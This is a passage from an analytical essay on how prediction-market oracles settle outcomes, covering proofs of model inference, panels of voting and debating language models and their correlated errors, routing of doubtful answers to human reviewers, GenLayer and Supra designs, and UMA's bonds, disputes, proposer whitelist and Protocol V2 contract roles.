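Faster checks examine only a sample of the computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) have the operator commit to all the intermediate numbers and reveal only those along a few random paths from the output back to the input. This takes milliseconds instead of minutes. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that a related check adds less than 1% to the operator's work. But the formal argument by Anchuri and colleagues covers only an operator who swaps in a model that behaves very differently. A bribed operator might want to run the right model and change one answer. Anchuri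 and colleagues tried several ways of forging such a run and caught them all, but this does not rule out a better forgery.

### Open and closed weights

If the weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can download them, rerun the saved input and dispute the result. People outside the company can then use their rights to challenge and inspect in practice. They can also compute the fingerprint themselves and confirm that it belongs to the promised model.

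Outsiders cannot rerun a closed model, which a company offers only through its own interface. Sending the question again does not count as a rerun, because the company decides which model replies. Yao and colleagues suggest letting authorised checkers rerun such models under contract. That would keep the weights confidential, but checkers would need the company's permission, whereas anyone can rerun an open model.

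Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs can both work without publishing the weights, although Solberg calculates that one proof system, Sable, would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs. Even a perfect proof shows only that the company used the weights behind a certain fingerprint. In *NanoZK* (2026), another proof system, the verifier compares that fingerprint with the announced model, but for a closed model the company itself makes the announcement. The company could train a model to favour certain answers, commit to it and then prove every run honestly.

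For most oracle questions, open weights with saved inputs and deterministic execution look like the best choice. The rule and the evidence are already public, so there is little need for hardware that keeps prompts secret, and traders have their own reasons to check the run. A closed model is justified only if it is accurate enough, or hard enough for an attacker to rehearse against, to make up for the lost openness.

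### A correct run with a wrong answer

Esposito and colleagues designed an oracle that awards carbon credits to landowners whose vegetation has survived. A classifier compares a new satellite image with an earlier one, and a zero-knowledge proof shows the smart contract that the classifier ran correctly. In one test, the second image showed fewer plants. A model with 23,365 parameters gave the pair a similarity score of about 0.07, well below the pass mark of 0.5, but a smaller model with 463 parameters gave it about 0.60 and so passed land that had lost vegetation. Esposito and colleagues could prove that both models had run correctly, so their design lets people appeal to a human jury even after the contract has accepted a proof.

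Likewise, in the rain market, if the model had read only the airport's summary, a trader who disputed the computation would find no faulty step. To win, the trader would have to show that it rained.

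## Panels of models and when to call in people

A model can run exactly as promised and still be wrong, so the operator can ask several models and compare their answers. In independent voting, each model answers alone and a program counts the votes. In deliberation, the models also read one another's answers and reasons, and may revise their own before the count. The panel in the rain market voted independently and split two to one.

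### What independent votes would be worth

The case for voting rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters are equally accurate, make independent mistakes and are each right more than half the time, a majority is right more often than any one of them, and the majority of a large enough group is almost always right.

If three models are each right 82% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right 55.1% of the time (0.82³) and exactly two are right 36.3% of the time (3 × 0.82² × 0.18). The majority is right 91.4% of the time, which cuts the error rate by about half, from 18% to 8.6%.

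Kota tried this with three models of about that accuracy on the 1,189 Kalshi questions. DeepSeek V3, the best of them, got 980 right (82.42%). A simple majority vote got 986 (82.93%). A vote weighted by each model's stated confidence, so that one very confident model can outvote two hesitant ones, got 992 (83.43%). A majority vote of three independent models would have got about 1,087.

Even the gain of 12 questions is uncertain. The tests in the thesis compare the panels with one another, not with DeepSeek, so they don't support Kota's claim that the gain is statistically significant. The 1,189 questions also come from only 703 markets, so many of them are not independent. The panel helped most in politics, where it was 79.4% accurate, against 76.2% for the best single model. On elections it did worse than the best model, 91.3% against 95.0%, because two wrong models sometimes outvoted a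 third that was right. On the 27 weather questions, the weighted vote got 19 right and the best single model got 21.

### Why models fail together

The expected gain is missing because the models often make the same mistakes. Kota's three pairs of models had error correlations of 0.53, 0.58 and 0.69, where 0 means that one model's errors don't help predict the other's and 1 means that both miss exactly the same questions. When DeepSeek was wrong, Meta's Llama was also wrong 77% of the time, compared with about 19% if their errors had been independent.

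According to a formula from survey statistics, *k* voters with an average error correlation of *φ* carry about as much information as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) independent voters. Kota's average correlation is 0.60, so the three models carried about as much information as 3 / 2.2, or roughly 1.4, independent voters.

Adding models to a panel doesn't help much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human readers had chosen. The nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes, and five of them would have been worth 1.96. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. More sophisticated ways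 of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of that gap, even with access to the correct answers. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so some of these errors are defensible readings. But that makes the test more relevant to oracles, which have to settle similar questions, such as whether 0.2 millimetres of drizzle counts as rain. The pattern also appears where the answers are less open to dispute. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

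In Kota's experiment, some of the correlation came from the design. All three models received the same sources, up to ten per question from a search service, so that any difference between them would come from reasoning and not from searching. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode in season 51 of *Saturday Night Live*. He did, but the sources listed confirmed hosts without mentioning him, and all three models answered No, so no way of counting their votes could have produced a Yes. Models that searched separately would probably share fewer mistakes of this kind.

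Other mistakes came from the models' shared habit of treating missing evidence as a reason to answer No. One market was about whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. The sources put the cuts at about $625 billion in the House bill and over $200 billion more in the Senate bill. All three models worked this out but answered No because no source confirmed that a bill had become law. Another question was whether the S&P 500 share index had passed a certain level. The models had only old forecasts to read and took the lack of later figures as a sign that it had not.

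In all of Kota's worked examples of ordinary error, the event happened and the models answered No. These hand-picked cases don't show how common a lean towards No is. But holders of No shares would profit from such a lean, and they would not need to plant a false report if they could rely on true ones being hard to find.

### Whether debate did the damage

Kota's deliberating panel used the same three models but was right on only 76.11% of the questions. Kota attributes the lower accuracy to persuasion, in which a correct model switches to another model's confident but wrong answer. The counts in the thesis do not support that explanation.

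The models gave 3,567 first-round answers and changed only 88 of them after reading one another's answers. Of those changes, 45 turned a right answer into a wrong one and 43 did the reverse. The OpenAI model had a net loss of ten correct answers, while DeepSeek gained six and Llama two. The overall net loss was two correct answers, but the debating panel's final verdicts were wrong on 81 more questions than the voting panel's.

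Undoing the revisions shows that each model was 75% to 76% accurate before the debate. The same models scored 81% to 82% in the voting experiment, so they were already five to seven points worse before they read anything from one another. Sorting the questions by whether the models initially agreed shows where the extra errors are.

| First answers | Voting panel | Debating panel |
|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | 978 questions, 114 wrong (88.34% right) | 1,002 questions, 198 wrong (80.24% right) |
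| Models disagreed | 211 questions, 89 wrong | 187 questions, 86 wrong |
| Total | 203 wrong | 284 wrong |

The whole gap comes from questions on which all three models gave the same answer before the debate. To overturn a unanimous panel, the debate had to change at least two of the three answers. The 88 changes fell on 83 questions, so this can have happened on at most five questions.

The instructions are a more likely cause. Kota describes the first round of the debate as identical to the voting experiment, but the prompts in the appendix differ. The models had to decide "based on the provided evidence" when voting and "based only on the evidence provided" when debating. The word "only" may have made them less likely to infer a Yes from incomplete sources. This is a guess, because the thesis does not report whether the extra errors were mostly wrong Nos. A fair test would count one set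 of first answers as the vote, then start the debate from the same answers and count again afterwards.

Such comparisons have found that debate makes little difference to accuracy. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), debating improved only slightly on the first votes of three groups of models, but it made the members of each group much more likely to be right or wrong together. *SLMJury* (2026) used small models as judges and found that no debating group beat its strongest member on yes-or-no judgements. When the models voted instead, the best jury of three beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points.

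*Debate or Vote* (2025) gives a mathematical reason why debate does not, on average, move models towards the truth. Suppose a model's belief is like ten counters, six for the right answer and four for the wrong one, and it adds one counter for each answer it receives. If the other models are also right 60% of the time, the new counter takes its belief in the right answer to 7/11 with probability 0.6 and to 6/11 with probability 0.4. Individual models' beliefs move up or down, but the average is 6.6/11, which is still 60%.

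This assumes that the models treat every answer alike. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) also cites a result by Hu and colleagues that discussion does raise expected accuracy if at least one answer fits the truth well enough to pull the others towards it. Arithmetic meets this condition because anyone can check a sum line by line. Kota cites an experiment by Du and colleagues in which the accuracy of three debating models on arithmetic rose from about 70% to 95%.

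The rain market could be like this too. One model found the gauge inside Paris, and the others could open the link and read 0.2 millimetres. Kota's models all had the same ten sources, so none had a document the others lacked, and the experiment did not test the best use of discussion. For an oracle, models should probably exchange evidence rather than verdicts.

The models on a panel should also vote before they discuss a question. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) found that a single round of debate removed almost all disagreement, and that by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous. A verification vote that corrected errors before the debate corrected none after it. Most of the convergence came from answering a second time and seeing the others' verdicts, and the arguments added little. Kota's models converged less, and 129 of the 187 disputed questions stayed disputed,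 perhaps because the models were told to change an answer only if they found a specific mistake. Even so, an operator that uses disagreement as a warning should record it before any discussion begins.

### Sending the doubtful questions to people

Disagreement among models is a useful warning even when voting adds little accuracy. When Kota's three models agreed, they were right 88.34% of the time. When they split, the majority was right only 57.82% of the time, so the operator of the rain market, who accepted a two-to-one majority, was relying on a result only slightly more reliable than a coin toss.

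When the models agree, their confidence helps to show how likely they are to be right. Kota divided the questions at the median of the three models' average confidence, which was 0.91 out of 1. Unanimous panels were right on 97.87% of the 563 questions above the median and 75.42% of the 415 below it. Among split panels, confidence made no useful difference (56.52% were right above the median and 58.18% below).

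An operator can use these two signals to decide which questions go to people. Scaled to 1,000 questions, Kota's results give the following.

| Questions settled automatically | Number settled | Number sent to people | Wrong answers among those settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 0 | 171 |
| Those with a unanimous panel | 823 | 177 | 96 |
| Those with a unanimous, confident panel | 474 | 526 | 10 |

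Reviewers find fewer mistakes per question as the operator sends them more questions. The panel is wrong on 75 of the 177 questions where it splits, so reviewers find one mistake for every two or three questions they read. In the next 349, where the panel is unanimous but less confident, it is wrong on 86, or one in four. It is wrong on one in 47 of the remaining 474, so reviewers would have to be right more than 97.9% of the time to improve on it.

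Human reviewers also make mistakes. If they got 5% of their questions wrong, the strictest rule would leave about 36 wrong answers (10 from the panel and 26 from the reviewers), and the middle rule would leave about 105. Their real error rate may be higher, since they would mostly see the hard questions.

The strictest rule also demands far more human work than present systems. By Kota's figure, people dispute only about 15 in every 1,000 of UMA's answers, whereas this rule would refer 526 to people, too many for token holders to vote on. Most of those questions would have to go to someone who can read the evidence and answer in a few minutes, and only those still contested could go to a vote.

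The 97.87% figure is less certain than it looks. It rests on 12 errors in 563 questions, which is consistent with a true rate of roughly 6 to 17 wrong answers per 1,000 questions asked. The range would be wider if it allowed for related questions from the same market. Kota also set the confidence line on the same questions that the thesis uses to report the result. An operator should set it on old questions and check it on new ones.

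Kota's rule also doesn't account for the money at stake. With a 2.1% error rate, accepting a unanimous and confident answer to the $1 million rain market would misdirect about $21,000 on average. That would pay for a lot of human review, but the same review would be a waste on a $200 market. A better rule would send a question to people when the expected loss exceeds the cost of review.

As a further improvement, Kota proposes letting the models abstain. Each had to answer Yes or No, even when all its sources were forecasts written before the event. If models could answer "the evidence is insufficient", a missing document might produce a mix of votes and abstentions instead of a confident, unanimous No.

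Anyone who knows the routing rule can try to exploit it. To get a false answer through, an attacker has to fool every model, which is easier if they all read the same pages. Kota points out that a planted source that fooled two models but not the third would produce a split and bring in a person. Separate searches would make such a split more likely, but they would also make it easier for an attacker to delay a correct answer, because one uncertain model is enough to hold it up.

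### Agreement with a vote is not accuracy

Models could also help later, after people have disputed an answer. Wen and colleagues replaced UMA's token holders, whose votes are weighted by stake, with models. The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, agreed with UMA's ruling in 232 of 259 disputed markets (89.58%). Wen and colleagues call the rulings the "ground truth", which assumes the voters are always right, but a model might be worth consulting because voters can make mistakes.

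Suppose that UMA ruled wrongly in 13 of the 259 markets, or 5%, and that every market had two possible answers. If DeepSeek made the same 13 mistakes, it was right in 219 markets, or 84.6%. If it disagreed with UMA on all 13, it was right in 245, or 94.6%. The agreement score is the same in both cases, even though comparing the model's answers with UMA's would have flagged none of the wrong rulings in the first case and all of them in the second. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to establish what happened in each market without relying on UMA, starting with the 27 in which the model and the voters disagreed.

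The test may have inflated the agreement. Telling the models to ignore anything published after UMA's decision does not remove later pages from the search results, and some of those pages would have reported the ruling. Wen and colleagues also do not report what a fixed rule, such as always answering No, would have scored.

The models tested were poor at predicting disputes from a market's rules, so an operator could not rely on them to arrange human reviewers in advance. In a test where half of the events were disputed, GPT-4o was right 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 57% of the time. Even 57% overstates how useful the predictions would be, because disputes are normally much rarer. Users had disputed only 558 of the 140,582 Polymarket events that Wen and colleagues collected, or about four in 1,000. Claude caught 34% of the disputed events in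 the test and wrongly flagged about 20% of the others. At those rates, it would wrongly flag about 200 of 1,000 ordinary events and catch one or two of the four disputes. Disagreement within a panel is a more practical signal because it appears after the models have seen the evidence.

### Panels run by many operators

In Kota's experiment one person ran all three models. An open oracle has to let strangers run them, and two published designs attempt this.

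GenLayer is a blockchain whose validators, the people or companies that run its computers, each use a language model to judge questions that ordinary smart contracts cannot. One validator, the leader, proposes an answer. The others run the same task and submit encrypted votes so that they can't copy one another, and a majority accepts or rejects the proposal. According to *Optimistic Consensus Mechanism*, an older page of GenLayer's documentation, the first panel has five randomly chosen validators, and a developer can ask for more.

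Anyone can then appeal within a set period by posting a bond. In GenLayer's *Appeals Process*, new validators first decide whether to reopen the case. If they do, a new leader produces a fresh answer, and the old and new validators review it together. The number of validators doubles with each further appeal until a majority forms or all of them have taken part. According to GenLayer's *Finality*, the original user or a third party can pay for the computing involved. A user in a hurry can pay for every validator to vote at once.

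GenLayer's documentation is inconsistent about who hears an appeal. Its overview describes a new, larger set of validators, but its page on appeals describes new validators joining the original ones. The difference affects the appellant's chance of winning. If six new validators joined five who had all voted No, a Yes would need all six new votes unless one of the original five switched.

GenLayer justifies the design by Condorcet's theorem, which requires independent errors. Five independent models that are each right 82% of the time would give a correct majority 95.6% of the time. With the correlation Kota measured, however, five models are equivalent to about 1.5 independent votes, and a thousand to 1.7. GenLayer's validators may do better than that, because they fetch web pages separately and can run different models. But its pages on consensus and appeals do not set a minimum number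 of different models for a panel, and validators have a reason to choose the cheapest adequate model.

Larger panels protect against dishonest validators. If an attacker controls 20% of a large pool, they have a 5.8% chance of holding a majority on a random panel of 5 and a 1.2% chance on a panel of 11. But a larger panel makes an appeal less likely to succeed when most validators share the same mistake. If 60% of validators run the same model, that model has a majority on 68% of panels of 5 and 75% of panels of 11, and it is certain to have one when everybody votes. An appeal to a larger panel is therefore a good remedy for bribery, but it is unlikely to correct an error that the most popular model makes every time.

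The design may soon be used to settle more than bets. In July 2026 a consortium of 27 companies led by the GenLayer Foundation launched Internet Court, an open standard for settling disputes between AI agents that trade for people or businesses (*GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes*, The Sociable, 2026).

Supra's *Threshold AI Oracles* (2025), a white paper from another blockchain company, has the models discuss a question before they vote. Agents on a committee take different roles, such as checking facts or looking for signs of manipulation, and argue in ordinary language. One agent then summarises the discussion as a proposed answer, which the others accept, reject or contest. If too few accept it (one suggested threshold is two-thirds), a different agent writes a new summary and the committee tries again. The paper reports no accuracy results, and the experiments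 on debate suggest that a two-thirds majority is weaker evidence after a discussion than before one.

Once enough agents agree, they sign the answer with a threshold signature. Each agent holds a share of a secret key, and a valid signature requires a minimum number of shares. A smart contract can check the signature cheaply. The signature proves that enough agents approved the answer, but not that they were right or that they reached their views separately.

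For numerical answers, Supra takes the median of 2*f* + 1 submissions, which tolerates up to *f* faulty or malicious agents. If two of five agents submit false temperature readings, the median still falls within the range of the three honest agents' readings. For a Yes-or-No question coded as 1 and 0, the median is the majority answer.

Supra also applies the median to categories, where it can fail. The paper's example is a market on a trade agreement, with 1 for signed, 2 for delayed and 3 for cancelled. If two agents answer "signed", two answer "cancelled" and one answers "delayed", the median is 2, and the contract pays the people who bet on a delay, although four of the five agents rejected that outcome. Requiring a majority for one option would instead show that the committee had not agreed.

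GenLayer and Supra also differ in what happens when the models cannot settle a question. GenLayer's appeals bring in more validators but never require a person to read the evidence. If the common models all treat the airport's summary as the weather in Paris, a trader who appeals will pay for more validators that give the same wrong answer, No. In Supra's design, a deadlocked question can go to a larger committee or, optionally, to human reviewers, and one option lets designated people amend an answer before it reaches the blockchain. Such a person could look up the city gauge and correct the answer, but could also hold No shares and have a financial reason to leave it wrong. Supra acknowledges that human oversight may bring back bias and central control.

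## Bonded answers and open challenges

Supra's design lets designated people correct an answer, whereas UMA's optimistic oracle, which settles most of Polymarket's markets, lets anyone who posts a bond challenge one.

### From question to payment

A market operator first sends the oracle a request, which according to UMA contains instructions for deciding the answer, a reward for the proposer, the bond size and a minimum challenge window. Once the event is over, a proposer submits an answer and posts the bond. If nobody disputes the answer in time, the proposer gets the bond back with the reward. Each request takes only one proposal, and only the first challenger can dispute it.

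Polymarket gives a typical bond of $750 and a challenge window of two hours. Polymarket Guide's *UMA Oracle* puts the reward at $2. With these amounts, a proposer must be right 99.7% of the time to break even, up from 99.5% in the earlier example.

A challenger posts a bond equal to the proposer's, and the loser of the dispute forfeits theirs. According to UMA's *FAQs*, a successful challenger receives half of the proposer's bond, or $375. An older Polymarket page lists the same reward and counts a ruling of "Too Early" or "50-50" as a win for the challenger. Polymarket Guide's *How Do Markets Resolve?* lists the reward as $250, with the rest going to the UMA Foundation. The two figures would agree if $250 of each $750 posted were a fixed fee and only the other $500 counted as the bond.

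When someone first disputes an answer on Polymarket, the oracle opens a second request with the same rules, and the market then depends on that one. If no one disputes the second answer, the market can settle after one more challenge window. If someone does, UMA's token holders decide, and the whole process takes four to six days. UMA explains that the second request stops a single careless proposer or challenger from holding up a market. According to OpenZeppelin (2026), a security firm that audited the newest contracts, token holders still vote on the first dispute, but that vote only decides who gets the first pair of bonds.

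### When a challenge pays

Let *q* be the chance that the next tier sides with the challenger, *B* the bond, *s* the share of the losing bond that the winner receives, and *c* the cost of checking the answer. A challenge makes money on average only if

*q*·*s*·*B* − (1 − *q*)·*B* > *c*, or equivalently *q* > (*B* + *c*) / (*B*(1 + *s*)).

With a $750 bond, a half share and a $20 check, the challenger wins $375 or loses $750, before subtracting the cost of the check. To expect a profit, the challenger needs *q* to exceed 770/1,125, or about 68%. If the prize is only $250, *q* must exceed 77%.

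A challenger's payoff depends on the ruling, even if the ruling is wrong. Suppose a meteorologist is 95% sure that it rained in Paris but expects token holders to rely on the dry airport gauge half the time. With *q* at 50%, the meteorologist would lose an average of $207.50 by challenging "No", including the cost of the check. Someone who believes that Paris stayed dry but sees an 80% chance that token holders will rule for "Yes" would make an average of $130 by challenging the same answer.

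An oracle can accept a false answer. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a March 2025 market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. No qualifying agreement existed, but a proposer answered Yes, someone challenged it, and the oracle accepted Yes anyway, so a challenger could be right about the deal and still lose the bond.

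The formula also leaves out the challenger's own bets. If the challenger holds 5,000 Yes shares that would pay out after a successful challenge, winning brings another $5,000, and the threshold for *q* falls from 68% to about 13%. Such bets give people good reason to look closely, but they also make weak challenges worthwhile. A $750 bond can discourage idle objections, but not objections from someone with a large bet. Under the two-request rule, forcing a vote on a correct "Yes" costs at most two lost bonds, or $1,500. For the holder of 400,000 No shares, that is worth the money if the vote has even a 0.4% chance of going wrong.

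### Why few people check

The $20 cost of checking matters little to someone who already suspects an answer is wrong, since *q* would have to exceed 66.7% even if checking were free. It matters far more to someone who must read many correct answers to find a wrong one.

If a share *e* of answers is wrong and every challenge to a wrong answer succeeds, checking an answer earns *e* × $375 on average. At $20 a check, more than 5.3% of answers would have to be wrong for checking to be profitable. Most checks should cost less than that. Liu and colleagues assumed that verifying a disputed market costs a voter $0.20 with the help of AI, $1 for about five minutes of a person's time and $4 for about 20 minutes. At those costs, a challenger would break even at error rates of 0.05%, 0.27% and 1.07%. But only the first challenger collects. If five people check every answer and are equally likely to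 be first, each needs an error rate five times as high to break even.

If people check answers only to win bonds, errors will not disappear. When errors are rare, checkers lose money and leave, careless proposers are caught less often, and errors increase until checking is profitable again. The error rate should therefore stay near the level at which checkers break even. Cheaper checks lower that level, so language models are promising checkers, as long as they do not tend to make the same mistakes as the proposer.

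Deliberate fraud is harder to deter with a bond. If the holder of 400,000 No shares proposes a false "No", a $750 bond deters them only if the chance of being caught is above 99.8%. As with checks on the computation, most of the protection comes from traders on the other side. These traders are less reliable when there are thousands of small holders, because each hopes somebody else will risk $750.

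Giving challengers a larger share of the losing bond would encourage them, but it would also make the second-account trick that Lee described cheaper for a dishonest proposer. The trick costs the proposer $375 if the winner gets half the losing bond, but would cost only fees if the winner got all of it. Lee suggests holding rewards in escrow and having challengers commit to a challenge secretly before revealing it.

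Another approach is to plant errors. The operator deliberately submits some false answers and pays whoever catches them, so that checkers find something often enough to stay. If 0.3% of answers are wrong and a check costs $4, the operator would need to plant about eight errors per 1,000 answers for a $375 prize to cover one checker's costs. The prizes would come to $3,000. Paying someone $4 for each of the 1,000 checks would cost $4,000 and would not show whether they had read anything. (Mamageishvili and Felten, whose work Lee cites, studied a related idea called an attention test.)

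Planting errors in live prediction markets would be awkward, though. The operator has to know the right answer beforehand and must withdraw the false one if nobody catches it, or the wrong people get paid. Meanwhile, the false answer could move the market's price, and an employee who knew it was false could trade on that knowledge. Practice questions with no money at stake avoid these problems, but they work only if checkers cannot tell them from real ones.

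Rewarding people for finding errors also gives them an unintended reason to create errors. UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) reports that some users encouraged newcomers to submit bad proposals and then disputed those proposals for profit.

UMA supplements bounties with other checks. Its documentation describes a verification team, which people can join through the chat service Discord, that looks for and researches bad proposals. Risk Labs, the company behind UMA, also has an automated review system that flags proposals for a longer challenge window. This checking continues when bounties are too rare to pay for it, but it makes the oracle depend on one company's attention.

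### How often people challenge answers

UMA's published dispute rate fell from about 2% of answers in spring 2025, when most disputes were over timing, to about 1.3% by August. According to UMA's current documentation, the optimistic oracle settles 99.8% of requests without dispute resolution, which leaves 0.2%. The decline could mean that proposers have improved, that more of the questions are easy, or that fewer people are checking, and the dispute rate alone is not enough to tell which.

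One of UMA's figures is also misleading. UMA's spring post says that voters agree on 99.6% of the requests that reach a vote. That number is 100% minus the 0.4% of all answers that people dispute on accuracy, so it doesn't measure how voters split.

Liu and colleagues collected a longer record of 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026. Of these, 1,792 (53.93%) ended as "too early", 823 as Yes, 640 as No and 68 as "unknown". An answer can be too early even if it later proves right. UMA gives the example of someone naming the Eagles as Super Bowl winners five minutes before the game ends.

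The 54% is not directly comparable with UMA's claim that over 80% of disputes were about timing, because the two figures cover different periods and measure different things. If a challenger says that an answer came too early and the voters disagree, UMA can count the dispute as one about timing, while the final ruling is Yes or No. Liu and colleagues' figure therefore excludes timing disputes that the challenger lost.

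The votes also give a rough idea of *q*. If none of the original proposals was itself "too early", every "too early" ruling is a win for the challenger, so challengers won at least 54% of the time. To bring their overall win rate above the 68% threshold, they would need to have won just under a third of the other 1,531 votes. That seems quite possible, but a Yes or No ruling shows who won only if the original proposal is known.

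### Limiting who may propose

Because so many disputes were about premature answers, UMA and Polymarket tried to prevent people from proposing them. A June 2025 governance proposal, UMIP-188, would have made proposing answers more expensive. Polymarket Guide's *Who is the Oracle Really For?* reports that the proposal drew heavy criticism for being too extreme. Some critics preferred to remove the "Propose Resolution" button from Polymarket's website, through which many inexperienced users found the oracle. Polymarket Guide argues that this would have kept out most beginners while leaving proposals open to anyone who knew how the oracle worked.

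UMA instead chose a whitelist of approved proposers, which it announced in August 2025 and began to enforce on September 5. The main reasons it gave were that inexperienced proposers were submitting wrong answers and losing their bonds, and that hundreds of voters were spending time on avoidable disputes. Over the previous three months, the addresses on the first whitelist had made 96% of all proposals and were 99.7% accurate, while everyone else was 85.8% accurate.

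By these figures, about 0.86% of all proposals were wrong, and the 4% from unlisted proposers accounted for two-thirds of the errors. If the listed proposers took over those questions and stayed as accurate, errors would fall by about 65%. The actual drop was similar. UMA found 59% fewer incorrect proposals and 68% fewer disputes from September 5 to October 8 than in August.

The match makes it likely that the whitelist caused most of the improvement, although UMA had no comparison group and the mix of markets may have changed. A more serious problem is that UMA usually learns of a wrong proposal because someone disputes it. If people had checked proposals less, both numbers would also have fallen.

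Challengers may check fewer answers. When 0.86% of answers are wrong, a challenger earns about $3.20 on average by reading one at random, but at 0.3% this falls to about $1.10. By Liu and colleagues' estimates, a five-minute check would then barely cover its cost, even without competition. Polymarket Guide's *What Changed?* adds that people may assume a listed proposer is right, and that voters may trust that proposer over an unknown challenger, which would lower *q* as well. The guide also says that discussion now tends to happen in the minutes or hours before a proposal, rather than over the two to four days of a dispute.

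Doubling the bond to $1,500 would double both the cost of a careless proposal and the reward for catching one, so checking would pay even if errors were half as common. Anyone with $1,500 could still propose an answer. The whitelist excludes people by track record instead of wealth, which is fairer to careful proposers with little money but does not reward checkers.

UMA has made the list less exclusive since it started, cutting the minimum from 20 proposals to five. The number of addresses rose from 37 to 156 in October 2025 and 177 in November. Newcomers can still qualify by building a record on Polymarket questions that have no whitelist, according to UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist*, but Polymarket decides which questions those are. Risk Labs manages the list and can change the criteria at its discretion. The addresses are public but their owners are anonymous, according to Polymarket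 Guide's *The Proposer Whitelist*. Critics quoted elsewhere in the guide say that most of the addresses belong to bots or to staff of Risk Labs and Polymarket.

On balance, the whitelist looks like a reasonable trade-off, because anyone can still challenge a wrong answer from a listed proposer. It would be much harder to defend if the right to challenge had also been restricted. Despite the whitelist, Polymarket's own rules page still read "anyone can propose a resolution" in November 2026.

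### Who decides how long to wait

Anyone can still dispute a proposal on UMA, but the time allowed now varies. The usual window is two hours. UMA says a simple sports result may need only 15 minutes, while Risk Labs can extend the window for a flagged proposal until its market review team ends the extension.

This is a sensible way to allocate attention, since a football score needs less scrutiny than a question about a war. But a 15-minute window is of little use to someone who is asleep or has to move money to post a bond. The short window also makes the flagging system an attractive target, because challengers have less time to react to a false answer that gets past it. Polymarket's public data service does at least show traders when a proposal is under extended review.

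### How Protocol V2 settles markets

In autumn 2026, Polymarket was moving to new market contracts, which it calls Protocol V2. Ordinary markets still depend on UMA. OpenZeppelin, which audited the connection in July, describes a new reporter contract, owned by UMA, that passes questions from Polymarket to the oracle and results back. It replaces an older adapter but keeps the rule that a first dispute leads to a second request. (Polymarket's changelog lists a "v2 oracle" separately from UMA's existing proposals and does not explain how the two are related.)

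The reporter and the oracle behind it give several powers to approved accounts.

| Role | Power |
|---|---|
| Requester (Polymarket) | Registers a market's rules and adds clarifications |
| Initializer (UMA's team) | Opens and reopens questions, and chooses the reward, bond and window |
| Resolver | Makes an answer final after the window or the vote |
| Request manager | Changes the bond, window, reward or list of proposers for a particular question |
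| Reporter's owner (UMA) | Appoints requesters and initializers, withdraws funds and upgrades the reporter |
| Oracle's upgrade administrator | Replaces the oracle's code |

Some of these powers are more dangerous than others. A resolver who refuses to act can hold up a payout, possibly forever, because OpenZeppelin found no time limit in the contracts, but the delay does not award the money to anyone. A request manager could help a false answer through by approving a friendly proposer and shortening the window, although anybody could still dispute it. An upgrade could change the rules altogether. When UMA introduced the whitelist, *UMIP-189* required both Polymarket and Risk Labs to sign any upgrade of that version of the oracle.

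OpenZeppelin's review offers no protection against these people, since it assumed that all of them were honest and competent. It found no critical or high-severity faults in the code. UMA resolved all eight medium-severity faults but left three of the five minor ones unresolved. One of these affects challengers, because a shorter challenge window that a manager had already set for a question can stay in force after UMA raises the minimum. UMA decided to correct such cases by hand, because rejecting the old settings automatically would block proposals.

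Another finding shows that Polymarket has its own way to settle a market. A change to the minimum window could have left markets unable to resolve through UMA, and OpenZeppelin noted that only Polymarket's administrator or arbitrator could then have resolved them. UMA fixed the fault. The audit covered UMA's contracts, not Polymarket's, so it does not establish whether the administrator can also replace an ordinary result this way.

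The power to clarify rules may matter more from day to day. If Polymarket added a note that only gauges inside the city count, it would almost decide the rain market before anyone voted. Polymarket says clarifications cannot change a question's fundamental intent, and the new contracts keep a permanent history of them. Traders can therefore see what changed and when, but cannot vote on it.

### Markets with no one to challenge

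Polymarket settles its "up-down" markets without any proposals. These are bets on whether a price, such as that of Bitcoin, will rise or fall over a set period. Polymarket compares an average price at the start with another at the end, both calculated by Chainlink, and Up wins if the second is equal or higher. Since August 2026, the five-minute crypto markets have used 60-second averages. An average is harder to manipulate than a single price, because pushing the market for a moment moves it only slightly. (Polymarket's rules page names only Chainlink, but its changelog says that some currency markets use Pyth, a rival price service.)

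This is quick and predictable, and a vote on a five-minute bet would make little sense. But if the feed is wrong, the rules allow no time to object. Access to the prices also matters, and from November 30, 2026, developers need a key from Chainlink to get its prices through Polymarket's live data service.

The changes affect the four rights in different ways.

| Change | Propose | Challenge | Judge | Inspect |
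|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer whitelist | Narrowed to approved addresses | Open to all, but less rewarding | Unchanged | Proposals and list are public; owners are anonymous |
| Variable windows | Unchanged | Shorter for some questions, longer for others | Unchanged | Extended reviews are visible |
| Reporter contract | UMA's team opens each question | Open to all | Token holders still vote; only a resolver can make the result final | Permanent record of clarifications |
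| Price feeds | Closed | Closed | Closed | Rule is public; live Chainlink data needs a key |

All of this concerns Polymarket's international site. On its separate American platform, the company's own markets team decides the results.

In the rain market, the meteorologist's first $750 would only lead to a second proposal. If another listed proposer also relied on the airport gauge, the meteorologist could post a second $750 and send the market to a vote. The $1,500 would then depend on whether token holders preferred the city gauge.

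## Votes by token holders and randomly drawn jurors

A vote will now decide what happens to the meteorologist's $1,500. The contract that counts the votes can check whether voters agreed with each other, but not whether they were right, so most oracles that use votes pay voters who side with the majority and penalise the rest.

### Why agreement might lead to the truth

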